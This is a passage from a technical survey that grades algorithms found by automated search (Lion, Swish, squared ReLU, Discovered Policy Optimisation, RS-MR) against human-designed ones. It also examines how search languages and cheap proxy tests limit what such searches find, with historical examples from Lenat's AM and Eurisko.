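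Batch size explains some of the disagreement. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and a sign function turns even a tiny error around zero into a full step in the wrong direction. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and found that larger batches greatly helped Lion on models of 124 million weights. With a longer warmup (a slower initial increase in the learning rate), it beat AdamW. But on models of 720 million weights, Lion did poorly even with large batches.

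These later tests make it doubtful that Lion is better than AdamW for training language models. In his survey *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) still calls AdamW the reference optimizer for most language model training. The tests covered only language models, so they do not overturn Lion's gains on images.

Muon, which people designed, has challenged AdamW more seriously. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as Muon to reach the same quality on small models, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion weights. They predicted that Muon's advantage would disappear at 7 billion weights for models trained on a moderate amount of data. However, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) later trained a 72-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and Muon achieved a lower loss than AdamW while using batches twice as large. In *When Does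 Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired tests with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when training time was equal, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced this overhead to below 10%.

Muon mixes the newest gradient into its running average much as Lion does, but it then adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, while Lion takes the sign of each entry separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed for advanced methods that use curvature, many of which also work on whole matrices.

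### Grading Lion

At its default settings, Lion behaves differently from sign descent with either kind of momentum, so it is more than a known method. It could be a variant of one or contain a new component.

The best argument that Lion contains a new component is the drop in accuracy when its second constant is removed. On the smaller image model, the drop was more than twice Lion's lead over AdamW. Earlier optimizer searches fixed how past gradients were averaged, so they could not have found this feature. Semenov and colleagues provide some independent support. They tried Nesterov momentum wherever an optimizer allows it. In their test of small models with the largest batches, Lion finished close behind the leaders, while sign momentum only matched AdamW.

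However, every part of Lion has a known purpose. Taking the sign makes the steps the same size, the average reduces noise, and extra weight on the newest gradient makes the method react faster, as Nesterov momentum does. Lion changes how much extra weight the newest gradient gets. To count as a new component, the second constant would also have to help when added to a different algorithm. *OLion* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It combines Lion's approach with Muon's and reports a lower loss than either on a language model with 7 billion parameters. But it compares complete optimizers, so it cannot show how much the second constant contributes.

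*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search also found sign-based updates, in a rule that keeps some of AdamW's components. This is evidence that signs are useful, at least in that search's 500-step training runs, but people knew about sign methods long before either search. Lion therefore counts as a variant, though the strongest one in this group. A fair comparison with a well-tuned Nesterov version of sign descent could still raise its grade.

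### Swish and squared ReLU

An activation function, such as the ReLU, is the operation a neural network applies to its intermediate values. It is part of the model, not the training rule, so a new activation function would be weaker evidence for new ways of learning than a new optimizer would.

In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le at Google combined simple functions into formulas and trained small image classifiers with them. Their best find was Swish,

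$$f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, Swish turns an input of 3 into 2.86 and an input of −1 into −0.27, while a ReLU gives 3 and 0. Replacing ReLUs with Swish raised the ImageNet accuracy of one network by 0.9 points.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already described $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ in 2016 and named it SiLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya also proposed it for reinforcement learning in early 2017, months before the search. The best case for a higher grade is that Swish adds the constant $\beta$, which a network can learn during training. But

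$$x \cdot \sigma(\beta x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\beta x),$$

so a network with SiLU can compute the same thing if the weights before the function are $\beta$ times larger and those after it are $\beta$ times smaller. Learning $\beta$ may change how training proceeds, but it does not give the network any new abilities. Swish is a known method.

Swish is also very useful. The Llama-style language models on which Semenov and colleagues tested optimizers use SwiGLU, a component built around Swish. The search helped show how good the function was, but did not invent it.

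*Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes a search for better Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that found squared ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, x)^2$. The search evolved programs made of basic operations, starting from an existing Transformer. With the resulting design, a language model of 500 million weights reached the same quality as a standard one using about a quarter of the computing power for training. Most of the gain came from squaring the ReLU and from adding small convolutions to the attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that relate the words in a text to each other. NVIDIA later used squared ReLU in its 2024 Nemotron-4 language models.

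The formula for squared ReLU was not new. Krotov and Hopfield had studied powers of the ReLU in 2016 in networks that store memories. The *Primer* team acknowledged such earlier work but knew of no earlier demonstration that these functions help in Transformers. Squared ReLU is therefore a known method if only the formula is graded, but a variant if the grade considers its use in Transformers. NVIDIA's later use of it shows that it was worth finding but has no bearing on whether it was new.

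### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Its policy gives each possible action a probability. The agent learns by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but a large change based on a few trials can ruin a good policy. PPO, a widely used human-designed algorithm, limits such changes. Let $r$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let $A$, the advantage, measure how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO usually stops rewarding further changes once $r$ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

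*Mirror Learning* (2022) set out a framework that includes PPO. Algorithms in this framework maximise the expected advantage minus a penalty, called drift, for moving away from the old policy. The drift must never be negative, and it must be zero and flat where the new policy equals the old one. Any drift function that meets these conditions guarantees, in theory, that the policy improves.

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues represented the drift with a small neural network. As *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains, they built the network so that it always met the conditions. An outer loop made random changes to the network's weights and trained agents with each version in Brax, a physics simulator. It then adjusted the weights towards the versions whose agents finished with the most reward. The rest of the algorithm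 came from an existing PPO program with its settings unchanged.

The result was a network, so people still had to work out what it did. Lu and colleagues studied its behaviour and wrote a formula that reproduces the main features, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its drift is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; z - k \tanh\frac{z}{k}\right), \quad \text{with } \begin{cases} z = (r-1)A,\ k = 2 & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ z = A \log r,\ k = 0.6 & \text{if } A < 0. \end{cases}$$

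The table compares what PPO and DPO try to maximise, which is $rA$ minus the drift:

| Advantage $A$ | Ratio $r$ | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| −1 | 0.56 | −0.80 | −0.69 |
| −1 | 0.3 | −0.80 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.20 | 2.93 |

For a bad action, PPO stops rewarding reductions in probability once it reaches 80% of its old value, but doesn't push it back up if it falls further. DPO rewards reductions until the probability reaches about 56% of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls below that. For a good action, DPO keeps rewarding increases far beyond PPO's limit, but the reward for each further increase shrinks.

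Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results in Brax for both the network and the formula, and say both also work in settings not used in training. They call DPO novel and credit the network with "original insights". The best argument that the search found a new component is that people learned something from the network that they could write as a formula and use without the network. In DiscoRL, a later and larger project, the learned rule remains a neural network.

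The argument for a lower grade is stronger. People designed the framework, and the search filled in one function for which PPO already had a version. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and Tan, 2019) had already added a "rollback" to PPO that pulls the policy back. DPO is a variant because its different treatment of good and bad actions is a useful refinement of known ways to limit policy changes.

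### Does any find reach the top grade?

*AutoML-Zero*'s best program is also a variant. Its most important features were all known. It multiplies two noisy copies of each input, which is unusual and arguably a new component, but the noise contributed little. Calling the whole program a known method would require an earlier algorithm with the same combination of features, and *AutoML-Zero* names none.

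None of these finds is a new principle. Lion has the best claim, because it led to a more general theory. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023), Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues showed that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ searches for the best weights between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, and they described a whole family of related optimizers. The limit arises because once a weight exceeds $1/\lambda$, the decay term $\lambda w$ is greater than 1 and outweighs the sign term, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient. Ordinary sign momentum with this kind of weight decay has the same limit, so the explanation does not depend on the feature that the search added.

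## How far do the chosen building blocks decide what is found?

Whoever chooses the primitives, the program format and the starting point for a program search does some of the work of discovery, and we can partly calculate how much. This is a fairer objection than the one sceptics often make, that program search returns only what its designers put in. Taken literally, their objection would also mean that no English novel is new, because every novel uses only existing letters.

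### What a change of language costs

Let $K_A(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program in language A that produces $x$, and let $K_B(x)$ be the same for language B. If both are general-purpose languages, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c.$$

This is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, meaning an A program that reads and runs B programs. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for $x$ gives an A program for $x$. The constant $c$ is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$.

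So no general-purpose language puts any algorithm out of reach. But each extra bit in a program's length doubles the time a blind search takes, so if a program is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, a search that would take an hour takes about 120 years. The constant in the theorem hardly matters for very long programs, but *AutoML-Zero*'s 14-instruction network takes fewer than 200 bits to specify, excluding its numerical constants, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that.

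The extra search time needed when a primitive is missing varies widely, as two of *AutoML-Zero*'s primitives show. The network it rediscovered uses the outer product, which takes two lists $a$ and $b$ and fills a table with all the products $a_i b_j$. Without this operation, a program could get the same table in three instructions instead of one, by copying $a$ across the columns of one table, copying $b$ across the rows of another, and multiplying the two tables entry by entry. At roughly 58,000 forms per instruction, the two extra instructions make a blind search about 3.4 billion times longer.

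The step function, the other primitive that might look like a large hint, gave the main search almost no advantage. It returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, which is what backpropagation through a ReLU needs. But the main search also had division, and a program that has already computed the ReLU can get the same 1s and 0s in one instruction by dividing the ReLU's output by its input (unless an input is exactly zero).

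### What AutoML-Zero's format supplied

The list of operations left out derivatives, but the format around the programs already contained a good deal of knowledge about learning. People had fixed the cycle of Predict and Learn, so the search never had to discover that a learner should compare each guess with the correct answer.

Less visibly, the test also supplies a squashing function. In two-class tasks, it turns the program's raw output $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ before it calls Learn. The usual error measure for such tasks is the logarithmic loss, $-y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$, where $y$ is the correct answer, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p - y$. A program that subtracts its prediction from the answer therefore gets the exact negative of this derivative, which is the direction that lowers the loss, although neither the program nor the search differentiates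 anything.

The format also limits the kinds of model that can appear. Every list in memory has as many entries as the task has features, and every matrix is square, so a hidden layer is as wide as the input. The search stops any program that takes more than four times as long as a plain neural network trained by gradient descent, so it would reject an algorithm that slow even if it were more accurate.

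Processing one example at a time rules out batch normalization, which computes, for each intermediate value $z$,

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a group of examples. But the format does allow layer normalization, a later relative that many language models use. It takes the mean and standard deviation over all the intermediate values of a single example, and the supplied operations can do this in six instructions. The best evolved program does not contain it. The format excluded one form of the idea, and the search failed to find the other.

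The lack of loops makes deep networks harder to find but doesn't rule them out. To add a third layer to the rediscovered network, a program needs about nine more instructions: one for the starting weights, two to compute the layer's output and six to train it. These are almost the same as instructions already in the program, but the search has to find them all again. Real and Liang suggest that loops or function calls would make such structures easier to find.

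Still, the search did assemble backpropagation without being given an instruction for carrying an error back through a layer. In the open space, the network is one of about $10^{54}$ programs with 14 instructions, so picking it out takes about 179 bits. The team's restrictions cut the number of programs to $10^{38}$, which supplied 53 of those bits, a little under a third, and left 126 for evolution. This count overstates the search's share, because many of the $10^{38}$ programs are renamed copies of each other and the team also chose data that such a network had produced.

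The main run, with 58 operations, had much less help. Its final program also computes a correct gradient, but it has only one matrix of weights, so it never has to propagate an error backwards. The best evidence that evolution can invent backpropagation therefore comes from the experiment in which people had made the search much easier. That experiment is still good evidence against the crude objection that the building blocks already contain the algorithm, although people had chosen them in a way that made it easy to find.

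### A program that rediscovered arithmetic

Researchers had this argument in the 1970s and 1980s about AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes how AM explored elementary mathematics by defining new objects and operations, collecting data about them and making conjectures that connected them. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to steer it towards promising topics. Starting from simple ideas about sets and lists, it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but it was surprising at the time that a program could get from sets to primes.

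Lenat first credited AM's performance to its heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article on research methods, objected that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance remained obscure. They complain in their introduction (reprinted in Partridge, 1990) that AI researchers often write a complex program and a theory of how it works, and that the program's success then seems to confirm the theory even where the two do not match in detail.

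AM had two tests for whether two lists were the same. The strict test required the same entries, and the loose one required only the same length. One of AM's procedures looked for a way to rewrite things in a standard form so that the strict test would give the same result as the loose one. For length, the standard form replaces every entry with the same mark, so a list of three things becomes three marks, and these lists of marks are the natural numbers. If that procedure is useful throughout mathematics, AM discovered numbers, but if its author wrote it with numbers in mind, he more or less put them in. A reader can't tell which from a general description of the program.

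Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* shifted much of the credit from the heuristics to the representation, which was Lisp, the language in which AM wrote its concepts. The following function, written here in a more familiar notation, tests whether two lists are the same. An "atom" is anything that can't be taken apart, including the empty list.

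```
def same(x, y):
    if is_atom(x) or is_atom(y):
        return x == y
    return same(first(x), first(y)) and same(rest(x), rest(y))
```

Removing the comparison of first entries from a function that tests whether two lists are equal leaves a function that only walks down both lists and checks that they end together. This small change turns it into a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting.

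*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 report, had already attributed AM's success to Lisp's deep ties to mathematics. AM was, in effect, mutating short pieces of Lisp, and those ties gave its mutations a high "hit rate". When Lenat applied the same mutations to heuristics, which took long stretches of Lisp to write down, they almost always produced useless rules, "often worse than useless". The same operators had succeeded in one domain and failed in another, so their success must have depended on how the language fitted the domain.

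This answers part of the criticism, since AM did not need to contain its discoveries ready-made. But another part stands, because good ideas were dense near AM's starting point as a result of the language, which people had designed with mathematics in mind.

### Eurisko and the unexplored game

With his next program, Eurisko, Lenat tried to restore the high hit rate by changing the language in which heuristics were written. Each heuristic, previously a single block of code, was now divided into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually produced another meaningful heuristic. Heuristics were also concepts in Eurisko, so the program could work on them as well as on mathematics.

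In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts. After roughly 500 hours, it had considered 1,000 more and judged 200 of them interesting, and people agreed. Among these were 11 valuable heuristics and 7 new types of slot, including one for rules that apply when a new function turns out to leave its input unchanged. However, it devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected this was because too many great minds had already explored those fields.

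The results were very different in a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a budget. The rules fill over a hundred pages, and Lenat entered them as 146 concepts. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows around $10^{50}$ designs. Eurisko changed its fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

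Eurisko started with a fleet of about 20 large, fast ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be best and what most players brought. It ended with 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet, fast and unarmoured, won in 1982.

Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited quirks of the game's rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that these ideas were loopholes from which a real navy could learn little.

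Lenat had typed in every rule those fleets were made from, but nobody had entered the fleets themselves. So known building blocks can yield results that surprise their designers. Unlike number theory, though, the game had barely been explored, and Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in little-explored fields. Searches for learning algorithms are more like the number theory case. Their primitives come from linear algebra and statistics, which researchers have been combining into learning rules for decades, starting with the short combinations.

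The credit is also hard to divide between Lenat and his program, Eurisko. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours Lenat read through the output, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. By 1987 the early excitement had faded, and Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

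### Dense but biased, open but sparse

AM and *AutoML-Zero* illustrate opposite sides of the same trade-off. A restricted language makes good programs common, but it favours the kinds of program its designers had in mind. Without those restrictions, good programs are much rarer.

Suppose an algorithm has 14 instructions that use only 8 of the 58 available operations. A designer who knows which 8 can drop the rest, which makes a blind search $(58/8)^{14}$, or about a trillion, times faster. But if the algorithm needs a ninth operation, that search will never find it. Including the ninth would have made the search only $(9/8)^{14}$, or about 5, times slower. A designer who knows roughly which extra operations might be needed can therefore include them with little slowdown, while one who has no idea must keep all 58 to avoid excluding the right one, and loses the trillionfold speedup.

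Another drawback of restricting the search space, as Real and Liang point out, is that people have to design it carefully, which takes up the time that automation was supposed to save. Chalmers built his knowledge into the terms of a formula, and DiscoRL's designers built some of theirs into value functions, which estimate future reward.

### Languages that grow

Library learning can reduce the trade-off by starting with general primitives and letting the search add its own. When a group of instructions proves useful in several programs, the search names it and can then use it as a single instruction.

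A library helps only if the search is selective about what it keeps, as the outer product shows. Suppose a search has only the three-instruction version and adds it to its library as a new function. Going from 58 operations to 59 makes a blind search for a 14-instruction program about 1.3 times longer, but each use of the new function saves two instructions, which shortens the search by a factor of 3.4 billion. Adding 100 useless functions, however, would make the same search more than a million times longer.

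The best-known system of this kind is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021. It solves small programming tasks, looks for fragments that its solutions share, and adds them to its language. It also trains a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need. It started from a bare form of Lisp and built general functions such as "map", which applies an operation to every entry of a list. When given a collection of physics formulas, it first built vector operations. This is progress on the problem of density, but the new functions were again ones that people had used for decades. The tasks also did not include designing a learning algorithm.

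A library of program fragments can grow only from programs that already work. In a search for learning algorithms, the first programs to work are usually familiar, so their fragments are too. Each addition makes programs in the same style easier to find and programs in other styles slightly harder to find. The early finds matter more as the library grows, and if they are poor, later searches build on poor parts.

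### A typed language for optimizers

A typed language goes the other way and builds expert knowledge in from the start. In July 2026, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, presented one for optimizers. Every quantity has a type, such as a matrix, a row or a block of a matrix, and a compiler rejects programs that apply an operation to the wrong type. This saves the cost of training programs that could never run. AdamW-like and Lion-like rules take only a few lines, and a simple version of Muon takes two:

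```
state m = beta1 * m + (1 - beta1) * grad
update = polar(m)
```

For a square matrix, the operation "polar" returns the nearest matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length one. This operation is the central step in Muon, and it is a primitive here. *AutoML-Zero*'s search would have needed a long program to imitate it, and the Google team's search for Lion lacked the functions needed for such methods.

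The search uses language models in four roles. One proposes hypotheses, another writes programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a reviewer scores the results for performance, novelty and compute use. If the search keeps failing, the reviewer can ask to extend the programming language, for example with a new operation that smoothly blends two updates.

The best result is RS-MR, which adds three steps to Muon. It rescales each row of the running average $m$ to the same length before applying "polar", divides the update by a damping factor, and multiplies each block of the matrix by two gates. The gates are larger where the update or the running average points the same way as the current gradient.

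Rescaling prevents a row with large gradients from determining the direction of the others. For example, suppose a running average has the rows (10, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. "Polar" turns them until they are 90 degrees apart. Without rescaling, the long row turns by only 5 degrees and the short one by 40. After rescaling, each turns by 22.5 degrees. The damping factor has much less effect. Its formula, $1 + 0.3\,\sigma(\cdot)$, applies an S-shaped function to a quantity that is never negative, so the factor lies between 1.15 and 1.3 before a final clipping step and does little more than slightly lower the learning rate.

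Li and colleagues trained a language model with 1.1 billion weights on about 3 billion tokens with each optimizer. They measured how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text:

| Optimizer | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 MB |
| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 MB |
| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 MB |

RS-MR is ahead of Muon by 0.57%, and it led at every checkpoint. All ten evolved optimizers in the final comparison beat Muon, so the lead is less likely to be luck. However, the team reports no repeats with different random seeds and does not describe tuning each older optimizer separately. The 12% gap in bits per byte between AdamW and Muon is suspiciously large. In the careful comparison by Wen and colleagues, tuned AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as much data as Muon, which would not normally produce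 a gap that size. If the baselines were poorly tuned, better tuning could erase RS-MR's lead over Muon.

On the four-grade scale, RS-MR is a variant. Its main direction is Muon's, and its gates follow an earlier method called MAGMA, which is why RS-MR's full title includes that name. Zimmer and colleagues' AI agent also improved Muon by rescaling before the adjustment. Li and colleagues report no test that removes the three additions one at a time, and say the reason for the improvement is still an open question.

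RS-MR also does not show that extending the language helped, because every operation in its published rule belongs to the language as the team describes it. The extensions are macros, abbreviations that the system expands into existing operations before it compiles a program. Macros and functions in a learned library can make an optimizer shorter and easier to find, but they cannot express anything that the language could not express before. Every program in this language turns a gradient into an update for an existing network, so finding a way of learning that needs another kind of model would require a different language.

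## How do cheap tests of quality limit what is found?

A search can find only algorithms that its primitives and program format can express, and it keeps those that score well. The scores nearly always come from small proxy tasks because realistic tests take too long. If a test takes a day instead of a millisecond, the same compute budget covers about $10^8$ times fewer candidates. With day-long tests, the main run of *AutoML-Zero*, which used 10,000 cores for five days, could have tested 50,000 programs instead of about $10^12$. Evolution needed about two million programs to find linear regression in a much easier search space, so the run would probably not have found even linear regression.

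Proxy tasks therefore make the search possible, but they also introduce errors. Some errors let bad programs through, and others discard good ones.

### The best of many noisy scores

A score from a small test is partly luck. Suppose that $N$ programs are equally good, and that each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score then exceeds the true quality by up to about

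$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

For a million programs this is 5.3 standard deviations (the exact average is 4.9), and for $10^{12}$ programs it is 7.4.

If a program is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 2,000 examples has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The top scorer among a million such programs would therefore look nearly five points more accurate than it is, if their scores varied independently. The true bias is smaller because programs tested on the same examples tend to fail on the same ones. *AutoML-Zero*'s best program beat a two-layer network by only 1.84 points, which would have meant little if Real and Liang had taken the figure from the search itself, but they measured it on images the search had never used.

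Selection still helps when scores are noisy, as long as true quality also varies between programs. If true quality has standard deviation $\tau$, then on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$ of the winner's lead is real. That fraction is half when quality and luck vary equally. Late in a search, though, most programs are close relatives, so their true quality varies little. If $\tau$ is a fifth of $\sigma$, only about 4% of the lead is real and the rest is luck.

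Evolution can make this worse because it designs each program from earlier winners. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), if someone designs $t$ models without looking at the $n$ test examples, the largest error in the models' test scores grows only as $\sqrt{\log t / n}$. If each design can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{t/n}$, so the test set may be worthless once there are more models than examples.

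In practice, reusing a test set seems to do much less damage. Arora and Zhang cite a study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions that used fresh test data and found little sign of the problem. New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did produce higher error rates, but models from before ImageNet existed showed a similar change, so the new images were probably harder. This evidence is reassuring about human research, but less so about program search, which tries far more candidates and chooses among them only by score.

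### How many tasks are enough?

Even without noise, a program may suit the search tasks and do badly on others. A standard bound limits how large this gap can be. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that someone draws $m$ tasks independently from the kind that matters. For a program chosen in advance, the chance that its average on these tasks exceeds its true average by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. There are $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $2^L e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $d$ and solving for the gap gives

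$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2m}}.$$

With probability at least $1-d$, no program's score is inflated by more than $\epsilon$, so this also covers whichever program the search picks.

At 58,000 forms per instruction, a 14-instruction program takes about 222 bits. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with $d = 0.05$, we need

$$m = \frac{222 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 31{,}000 \text{ tasks}.$$

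*AutoML-Zero* searched on 36 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For 36 tasks, the bound on the gap is 1.48, which guarantees nothing because scores cannot differ by more than 1. Real and Liang turned each pair into 100 tasks by compressing the images in 100 random ways, but tasks from the same pair use the same photographs, so they are far from independent. Even 3,600 independent tasks would only guarantee a gap below 0.15.

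The bound is very pessimistic. Chalmers scored 35-bit rules on 20 tasks, for which the formula allows a gap of 83 percentage points, but the gap he measured was 0.4 points. One reason is that the bound has to hold for every program in the space, including strange ones that no search would reach. It also counts renamed copies of a program as separate programs and allows for scores that jump between 0 and 1 from task to task. If scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly 1,250 tasks are enough for the 222-bit program.

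Arora and Zhang get a more useful bound by counting only the bits needed to describe a model to an expert who knows everything published before the test data existed and nothing since. For ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, this takes 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they count. The model's measured error on ImageNet is 4.49%, counting an image as wrong if the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. Using the 426-bit description, their bound puts the true error below 7.39%.

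By this count, a rediscovered algorithm needs less evidence than a new one, because an expert can understand "gradient descent" from a couple of words, while a new algorithm has to be described in full. The same set of tasks therefore guarantees less about a new algorithm than about a known one.

### Right by accident

In some of *AutoML-Zero*'s programs, the learning rate was the length of a vector that the program had computed for another purpose:

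```
s2 = norm(v1)
```

On the search tasks, this length happened to be a good learning rate. Real and Liang call this hyperparameter coupling and report that it could make a program's performance drop dramatically on data with more features.

A rough calculation shows why. If the entries of a vector keep their typical size, its length grows with the square root of their number, so going from 16 features to the 3,072 of a full CIFAR-10 image makes the accidental learning rate about 14 times larger. But each step of the six-line regression program multiplies the error by $1 - \eta|x|^2$, and $|x|^2$ grows in proportion to the number of features, so the learning rate should be 192 times smaller. The accidental value is therefore about 2,700 times too large.

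Tuning the program's constants does not fix this, because the learning rate is no longer one of them. Real and Liang had to read the code to find such lines and replace them with tunable constants, which restored the performance. Accidental fit can hide a discovery as well as produce a false one. Without this repair, a test on larger images would have rejected a good algorithm because of one bad line.

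Candidates also sometimes exploit flaws in the scorer. If a test presents all the examples of one class before those of the other and reveals the correct answer after each guess, a program that repeats the last revealed answer will score almost perfectly without using the features. More tasks of the same design would not expose the flaw. This problem also occurs in searches where language models write the programs.

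### Advantages that grow with scale

A good algorithm can also look unimpressive in a small test because its advantage appears only with more computing power. One way to measure such an advantage is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that a new algorithm's gain is $(C/C_0)^{1/4}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation the old method uses:

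| Computation | Gain |
|---|---|
| $C_0 / 10{,}000$ | 0.1 |
| $C_0$ | 1 |
| $10{,}000 \times C_0$ | 10 |

A search that tests at the smallest size would discard this algorithm, because at that size it needs ten times as much computation as the old one.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, grew with the level of quality required. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using models with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The paper estimated the factor at about 77 for the amounts of computation in use in 2017.

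They then extended these trends to 2023 and estimated that all the improvements they considered had together made training 3,360 times more efficient. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements they tested, such as better activation functions and optimizers, mostly gained less than a factor of two each, and those gains showed little sign of growing with scale.

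Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited computation is an obstacle to discovering such improvements as well as to using them. They also raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Their main example is less extreme, because the Transformer was already well ahead in the smallest comparison. A search at that size would have underestimated its advantage but still kept it. That comparison corresponds to about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations of training, while an average test in *AutoML-Zero* took a few milliseconds on one core, by a rough estimate less than a millionth as much computation. These experiments don't establish which design would win with so little computation.

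The estimate for 2023 is extrapolated a long way from small models, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little. The controlled comparison is better evidence about these two designs, because historical models differ in many ways at once.

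*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Computing budgets were growing, so researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they needed them. If so, algorithms that work well at small scale may be plentiful but neglected. That would help anyone who wants to use algorithms at small scale, but not a search that tests on small tasks to find algorithms for large models.

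Other advantages shrink with scale. Wen and colleagues found this for Muon, and Semenov and colleagues found it for Lion. A small test would have overstated both optimizers' advantages.

### Do small tests rank candidates correctly?

A search doesn't need accurate scores if the ranking is right. The best data on rankings come from architecture search, where researchers have trained every network in some small search spaces. *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) did this for 15,625 ways of wiring a network module and 32,768 choices of layer widths, on three image datasets. The ranking of wirings was broadly similar on all three, but the agreement fell sharply among the best networks. The rankings of layer widths differed considerably between datasets.

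Training the same network twice also gives different results. Dong and colleagues ranked the top 20% of wirings twice, once from single training runs and once from averages over several runs. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between 0.70 and 0.77. So even on the full-size task, single runs put roughly one pair in eight in the wrong order.

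Some ways of saving computation distort a test's ranking of candidates less than others. *EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) ranked 50 random networks under 200 reduced versions of the same CIFAR-10 test. Making the networks narrower usually preserved the ranking and often improved it, perhaps because narrow networks overfit less. Shrinking the images was less reliable. For the same number of training steps, using all the images for fewer passes worked better than using some of the images for more. The reduced test that Real, Aggarwal and colleagues had used in their architecture search was less consistent than several of the alternatives. With a test that was both faster and more reliable, and a staged procedure, *EcoNAS* shortened such a search from 3,150 GPU-days to 8 and found networks of comparable accuracy.

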